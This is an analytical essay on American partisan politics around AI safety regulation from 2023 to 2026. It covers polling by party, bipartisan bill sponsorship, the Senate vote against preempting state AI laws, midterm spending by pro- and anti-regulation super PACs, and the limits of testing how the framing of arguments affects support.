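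In 2025 Gallup ran a survey with Eric Schmidt's Special Competitive Studies Project. Respondents could choose to keep safety and data-security rules even if AI developed more slowly, or to develop AI as fast as possible with fewer rules. Vigers and Lall reported in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* that 88 per cent of Democrats and 79 per cent of Republicans chose the rules. Only 9 per cent of all adults chose speed. Gallup did not ask which rules people had in mind, so those who chose the rules could include people who cared only about data security.

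In December 2025, Navigator Research, a progressive polling project, found that 63 per cent of Democrats and 59 per cent of Republicans favoured more regulation to limit AI's potential harm to society. By the following October, according to Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the figures were 74 and 61 per cent. Support had risen in both parties, but it rose more among Democrats, widening the gap from 4 points to 13.

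The next table compares these results with those from a July 2026 YouGov poll and *Trump and AI*, a September 2026 survey of 1,007 likely voters.

| Poll | What respondents agreed with | Democrats (%) | Republicans (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, 2023 | Federal regulation of AI is very or somewhat important | 82 | 71 |
| Vigers and Lall, 2025 | Keep safety and data rules even if AI develops more slowly | 88 | 79 |
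| Navigator Research, December 2025 | There should be more regulation | 63 | 59 |
| YouGov, July 2026 | AI is advancing too quickly | 68 | 56 |
| *Trump and AI*, September 2026 | Safety is a higher priority than innovation | 80 | 73 |
| Navigator Research, October 2026 | There should be more regulation | 74 | 61 |

The polls are worded too differently to show a trend, but in each one a majority of Republicans and a larger majority of Democrats favored caution. Republicans continued to want rules after their party took power. In a survey of 1,330 adult citizens in February and March 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that most Republicans, like most Democrats, thought the government had done "too little" to regulate AI.

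Voters disagreed least about loss of control, the danger advocates had been most reluctant to mention. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) described an October poll by the Associated Press and NORC in which about eight in ten adults, including most Democrats and most Republicans, thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About three-quarters of Democrats but only half of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported that most of the 2,051 adults in a September survey feared that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and that their views did not closely follow party.

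These polls came after a summer of news about AI agents breaking into other companies' computers, so they cannot show how voters would have reacted in 2023. An earlier academic survey, from 2025, is covered in the Cobb County Courier's *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*. It found that 56 per cent of Americans worried that AI would threaten the future of humanity, and that Republicans and Democrats were similarly apprehensive about AI in general.

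Voters can share a worry without giving it much weight. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* reports that a 2025 poll for the Seismic Report found existential risk ranked last among the public's AI concerns in every demographic group. A legislator who reads both sets of figures will conclude that few people would object to a law on runaway AI or base their vote on it.

Addressing present harms also had more Republican support than the argument for avoiding ethics groups implied. Voice of the People's *Current Polling on the Government's Role in Regulating AI* cites a January 2023 YouGov poll in which 67 per cent of Republicans and 77 per cent of Democrats favoured "requiring companies to regularly audit their algorithms for bias and discrimination". Fox News found a gap of about the same size on regulation in general. Bias became a partisan subject among politicians and commentators,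 but at the start of 2023 most Republican voters had not followed them.

### Rules against a lead over China

Opponents of regulation argue that rules will hand China the lead in AI, and several pollsters have asked voters to weigh caution against keeping that lead. Balara (2025) reported for Fox News that in December 2025, eight in ten registered voters preferred careful development to rapid progress that would keep America ahead of countries like China. Conservatives were among the groups more inclined to favor rapid progress. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports that in an April 2026 survey, most voters chose stricter rules even if that might mean giving up the lead. Republicans were less supportive than Democrats.

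Yet most people in the CBS survey thought America must develop AI faster than China, and 79 per cent of Gallup's respondents thought it important for the country to have the most advanced technology. Voters seem to want both AI rules and a technological lead, and which one they favour in a poll depends on whether the pollster mentions the trade-off.

The parties do divide over working with other governments. In a Fox News poll from May 2026, six in ten Democrats wanted the United States to coordinate its AI regulation with other countries, and six in ten Republicans wanted it to act alone. Gallup had found Democrats almost twice as likely as Republicans to favour developing AI with a broad coalition of allies. A campaign for a treaty would therefore start with a partisan divide that a campaign for testing does not face, although some conservative men in the Engagious groups liked the idea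 of a binding agreement.

One proposal drew more support from Republicans than from Democrats. In a 2024 poll of 1,040 Americans reported by TIME, 73 per cent of Republicans and 59 per cent of Democrats wanted to make it illegal to export powerful AI models to potential adversaries such as China. Rivalry with China brought Republicans towards a measure that safety advocates liked, but the measure was aimed at China and put no new duties on American companies training or testing their own systems.

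### Sponsors and votes in Congress

Legislators from both parties put forward each of the main federal proposals on catastrophic risk. This count includes only those who launched each proposal.

| Proposal | Republicans | Democrats | Independents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four senators' framework, April 2024 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, late 2024 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill on testing advanced AI, 2025 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
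| Great American AI Act (discussion draft), 2026 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The even balance between the parties is weak evidence of broad support, because legislators often look for a partner from the other party before they announce anything. It reflects that custom more than the number of colleagues who would follow. The six Republican entries also represent only four people, since Romney and Moran each appear twice, and Romney has left the Senate.

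AI brought together some senators who had failed to agree on other technology bills. Mehlman and Perault cited John Thune of South Dakota and Amy Klobuchar, who had disagreed on app stores and online news but introduced an AI accountability bill together. Thune became Senate majority leader in 2025, so the safety community could at least say that the most powerful Republican senator had once sponsored AI rules, though those rules did not address catastrophic risk.

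The clearest recorded vote came on 1 July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from Trump's budget bill. House Republicans had passed the bill with the ban in it. Fifty-two Republicans joined every Democrat in voting to remove the ban, and only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to keep it.

A 99–1 vote usually means that one side has given up. Leicht thinks the technology investors and officials around Trump, whom he calls the tech right, backed away as soon as the ban on state AI laws became a prominent issue that they expected to lose. The alliance against the ban was very large and included unions, child-safety groups and populists on the left and right. Many of its members wanted to protect children, workers or their own state's powers. The vote therefore shows that Republicans would not strip states of the right to regulate AI while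 the public was watching, but not that 99 senators wanted to prevent an AI catastrophe.

In mid-2026 that same alliance helped defeat a bill that offered safety advocates far more. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, released a discussion draft of nearly 300 pages called the Great American AI Act. Leicht writes in *The Flood* that it would have turned the most ambitious state laws on advanced AI into federal law and made them easier to enforce. It would also have strengthened and funded the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the renamed safety institute. In return, it would have overridden many state laws on AI development, as the industry had long asked.

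Prominent safety groups rejected the draft outright because it would override state laws. Americans for Responsible Innovation ran advertisements against Trahan that left out the draft's safety measures. The advertisements linked the override to civil rights violations, murders and school shootings, and one ended with a candlelight vigil for dead children.

Leicht, who says he liked the draft, thinks the groups were betting that public anger would bring a better offer if they waited. He also thinks they were unwilling to break with allies who would never trade state laws for narrow rules on advanced AI. He considers neither motive unreasonable and doubts the bill would have passed anyway. But he worries about the next legislator with an unorthodox idea, who now knows that proposing it may bring an attack from the people it was meant to please. A Republican and a Democrat had agreed on a safety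 bill, and the loudest objections came from the safety movement.

### The midterm elections

By autumn 2026, supporters and opponents of AI regulation were both spending heavily on candidates. Public First, funded by Anthropic's Dario Amodei and others who want stricter rules, spent more than $63 million. Leading the Future, funded by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and other technology figures, spent at least $54 million. According to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, 10 of Public First's 17 congressional candidates won, as did 41 of the 48 whom Leading the Future supported. The second figure overstates the industry's success, since many of its candidates had safe seats and no particular record on AI.

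Both networks backed candidates in both parties to keep the issue from becoming partisan. Public First's Republicans included Celeste Maloy of Utah, who had introduced a bill on testing AI systems for nuclear risks. But its Republican candidates mostly did worse than its Democrats, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*, a summary of a TechCrunch report. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reported that most Republicans backed by AI committees on either side, including the industry's, lost.

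The whole Republican Party had a bad night, so the losses are weak evidence about AI. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reported that Democrats won control of Congress and that voters' anger about data centres helped them in some important races. Many had campaigned against the tech industry. Politico's *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler) described Democrats in Texas, Ohio, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania who won after campaigning on unease about AI. Greg Casar of Texas, who chairs the House progressives, wanted the new majority to make protecting people "from AI billionaires" a top priority. Senator Ed Markey of Massachusetts promised the companies so many subpoenas that they would have to plant new forests. Jon Ossoff of Georgia remarked that technology titans were building bunkers while warning of extinction.

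This is close to what advocates had feared in 2023, except that their cause was on the winning side. A party that wins by attacking an industry has a reason to do it again, and its opponents have a reason to defend the industry or change the subject. Leicht wrote that even before the vote, congressional leaders were encouraging members to take no position on AI because any race that touched on it attracted so much money.

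Some Republicans still moved towards regulation. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the governorship of Florida and then supported the kind of state AI rules that the group's donors oppose. Few people in the Associated Press poll thought either party had an advantage in handling AI.

The new majority also needs support from both parties, as advocates did in 2023, because its bills must get 60 votes in the Senate and the signature of a Republican president. Jesse Hunt, a spokesman for Leading the Future, has an interest in seeing supporters of regulation fail, but he made the same point after the election when he advised them to "focus on a broad coalition for action".

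### From the repeal to the accord

Support split along party lines first, and most sharply, in the presidential race. In their July 2024 platform, Republicans promised to repeal Biden's "dangerous" executive order, which they said hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas" on AI. Instead, they promised AI development based on free speech and human flourishing, without mentioning weapons, theft or loss of control, all of which the order's reporting rules covered.

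Trump revoked the order within hours of taking office in January 2025. Three days later he signed a replacement directing officials to review everything done under the old one and to write a plan for American dominance in AI that would be free of "ideological bias". The resulting AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, recommended removing references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the government's main guide to managing AI risk. It also recommended research into how models work and how to control them, and tests of advanced models for national-security dangers.

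That division is the best evidence that separating catastrophic risk from AI ethics had some effect on Republican officials, or at least that they could tell the two apart. Leicht thought the plan offered something substantive on safety but pointed out that it was not yet policy. It also left companies free to decline. After the Senate refused to override state AI laws, Trump bypassed it in December 2025 with an order creating a Justice Department task force to challenge those laws in court.

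Events then pushed the administration towards some oversight. After the June 2026 order on early access to new models, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. According to the Associated Press, the accord amounts to self-policing, and no court can enforce it. Biden too had collected voluntary promises from AI companies, in July 2023, before he ordered them to report to the government. In three years the executive branch had gone from voluntary commitments to compulsory reporting and back, the kind of reversal Heninger had described in climate policy.

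Trump had not yet brought his own voters to a settled position on AI. In the September survey *Trump and AI*, 77 per cent of Republicans approved of his job performance, but only 40 per cent approved of his AI policy, and 42 per cent were unsure. A party leader's cue works when voters have heard it and know which position their side is taking. Many Republicans apparently had not heard Trump's cue, or did not like it.

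### Experiments on wording

None of this shows whether the way advocates described the danger mattered. A researcher could test that by randomly assigning people to read different arguments for the same policy (terrorists, China, extinction or present harm) and comparing support within each party. Such experiments are very rare. Hoes and Gilardi randomised what people read, but they measured concern about various harms, not support for a law by party. Engagious changed its script between two rounds of focus groups and published no sample sizes.

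Ordinary polls can mislead about whether national security wording raises Republican support for AI regulation. In May 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI 2026) polled about 750 Republican voters, and 85 per cent favoured independent audits of advanced AI companies to verify that their systems "do not pose major national security risks". In October only 61 per cent of Republicans told Navigator they wanted more regulation. The 24-point gap does not show that the words "national security" raised support, because the polls differed in other ways. ARI, which lobbies for audits, described a specific safeguard and mentioned no drawbacks, while Navigator asked about regulation in general, which many conservatives dislike on principle. To isolate the effect of the wording, ARI would have had to ask half its sample about the same audits without the security clause, and there is no sign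 that it did.

A proper test would also need far more people than most polls interview. Suppose that three-quarters of each party already support a policy, and a researcher wants to detect a security message that moves Republicans five points more than it moves Democrats. By the usual standards (a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm and an 80 per cent chance of catching a real effect), each party needs this many people for every message:

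4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.75 × 0.25 ÷ 0.05² ≈ 2,350

Testing four messages and a control group in each of two parties would take about 23,500 respondents. A survey of 1,000 could detect only very large differences. High support also makes effects harder to detect, because a message cannot raise a figure of 80 per cent by much. Framing may have more effect on how strongly people hold a view, or on which politicians feel safe acting on it, and a simple count of who agrees measures neither.

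### Biden's order and the missing Republican sponsors

A rival explanation is that wording mattered much less. In an online discussion of AI governance advocacy in 2025, one participant argued that safety advocates had not been careless about sounding partisan. They had offered technocratic proposals to Biden's officials because those officials were in power. In the participant's view, the administration's adoption of some of these proposals was enough to turn Republicans against a subject that had been fairly neutral.

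An advocate whose own group had drafted legislation agreed about the cause and concluded that advocates should endorse only bills with sponsors from both parties, a test no executive order can meet. He thought they should have persuaded some Republicans to declare their support publicly before anything took effect. He argued that going around Congress was especially unwise in this case because the order reduced the danger only slightly. A company could report that its model looked risky and still release it. In his view, real protection needed further laws, and bypassing Congress made those laws harder to pass.

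The first participant defended the order. Many people had believed that Congress would not act soon, and if time is short, an executive order looks better than an indefinite wait. The order had also drawn attention to safety tests and made it normal to discuss regulating how companies train models as well as how they release them. Requiring companies to report bad results also gives them a strong incentive to have fewer of them.

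Others doubted that the opposition would last. One advocate thought Republicans opposed whatever Biden had supported, but only weakly, and noted that some in Congress were working on protections for AI whistleblowers. He added that the Republican staff he met in 2025 were not hostile to reducing catastrophic risk but were waiting to hear Trump's official position.

Later evidence supports much of this. In Pew's surveys, Republicans and Democrats swapped positions on confidence in government when the White House changed hands. In June 2026 Trump signed an order that repeated some of the tasks in the Biden order he had cancelled, which suggests that a Republican could accept the content once it no longer carried Biden's name. But the comparison is imperfect, because powerful new models had alarmed the White House by then, and the new order asked companies to do voluntarily what Biden had required.

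Republican voters' concern about AI had begun to fall by 2024, while Biden was still president, so Trump's return cannot explain the whole decline. Republicans also kept supporting regulation in polls long after Biden's order had tied the issue to him. If the order turned anyone against regulation, it was mainly politicians and activists.

Conservatives may also have disliked the order for its commitments on equity and collective bargaining. In their platform, Republicans complained about left-wing ideas, which suggests that they objected to the order's contents as well as to Biden. An order covering only weapons and theft might have lasted longer, though it would still have had no Republican defenders.

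The bills with sponsors from both parties did not pass. Neither the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, whose sponsors included the Republicans Romney and Moran, nor the draft that Obernolte, also a Republican, wrote with Trahan became law. The advocate's rule could still be right in another way, because a law that some Republicans had voted for would have been harder to undo than an executive order, which Trump could cancel with a signature. No such law passed, so no one can test this.

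### A movement with no Republican base

Leicht offers another reason why Republican officials found it easy to turn on the safety community. Since 2025 David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, had repeatedly attacked effective altruists and safety advocates. This puzzled observers, because many of the people he attacked like technology much more than the populists who want to protect jobs or keep children off chatbots do. Leicht's explanation is that "there are no effective altruists in the GOP, no AI safety senators". If Sacks had dismissed fears about jobs or teenagers' mental health in the same way, powerful Republicans would have taken offence and questioned his place in the White House. Safety advocates had no such protectors, so Sacks could attack them without political consequences.

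Leicht argues that the Christian right and the jobs populists bring voters in states Republicans need to win, and that a president has to keep them content. The tech right brings money, expertise and connections, so Leicht thinks it gets its way mainly on subjects few voters notice. The safety community brought expert credibility but very few votes.

Hawley is the obvious counterexample to the claim that safety advocates were a safe target for Sacks, since he sponsored a bill to test advanced AI for catastrophic dangers. Leicht thinks legislators risk little by sponsoring such bills when they don't expect them to pass, and he suspects that the populists' interest in safety is secondary to their other complaints. Leicht may be underrating Hawley, who has attacked the industry since the 2023 hearings. But Hawley is only one senator, and the claim requires only that attacking safety advocates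 caused Sacks no trouble in his own party.

If Leicht is right, advocates spent 2023 and 2024 choosing arguments when their bigger problem was a lack of voter support. A well-chosen argument may persuade a senator to listen, but it gives him no reason to defend the people who made it when an adviser to his own party's president mocks them. He needs constituents who would be angry if he didn't. Activists quoted by Transformer want the safety movement to win such people over by joining campaigns about jobs, children and data centres. Leicht opposes this because he fears that a popular movement would drop catastrophic risk in favour of more popular issues and waste the safety community's credibility as experts. The groups that fought the Trahan–Obernolte draft had joined such a coalition, and its other members' priorities then limited which deals they could accept.

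### What a comparison would need

Within about two years, ChatGPT made AI a household subject, advocates chose their framing, Biden issued his order, and Trump returned to power. Nobody can separate the effects of these events, because they happened only once and in one country. Republican officials might have turned against AI regulation even without Biden's order, because technology investors had joined Trump's coalition. The advocates' security language might also have delayed the partisan split and made it less severe, but there would be no way to observe that success.

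American states are a better guide than other countries, few of which divide over new issues as readily as the United States does. The states share a language, a press and a set of AI companies, and their legislatures consider similar bills with different sponsors. A researcher could match bills with and without Republican co-sponsors, record how each side described the danger, and see which laws survived when the other party took over. There has been little time for such evidence to accumulate on catastrophic risk. Democrats enacted the laws in California and New York, and Republicans, who might want to repeal them, have not since taken power in either state.
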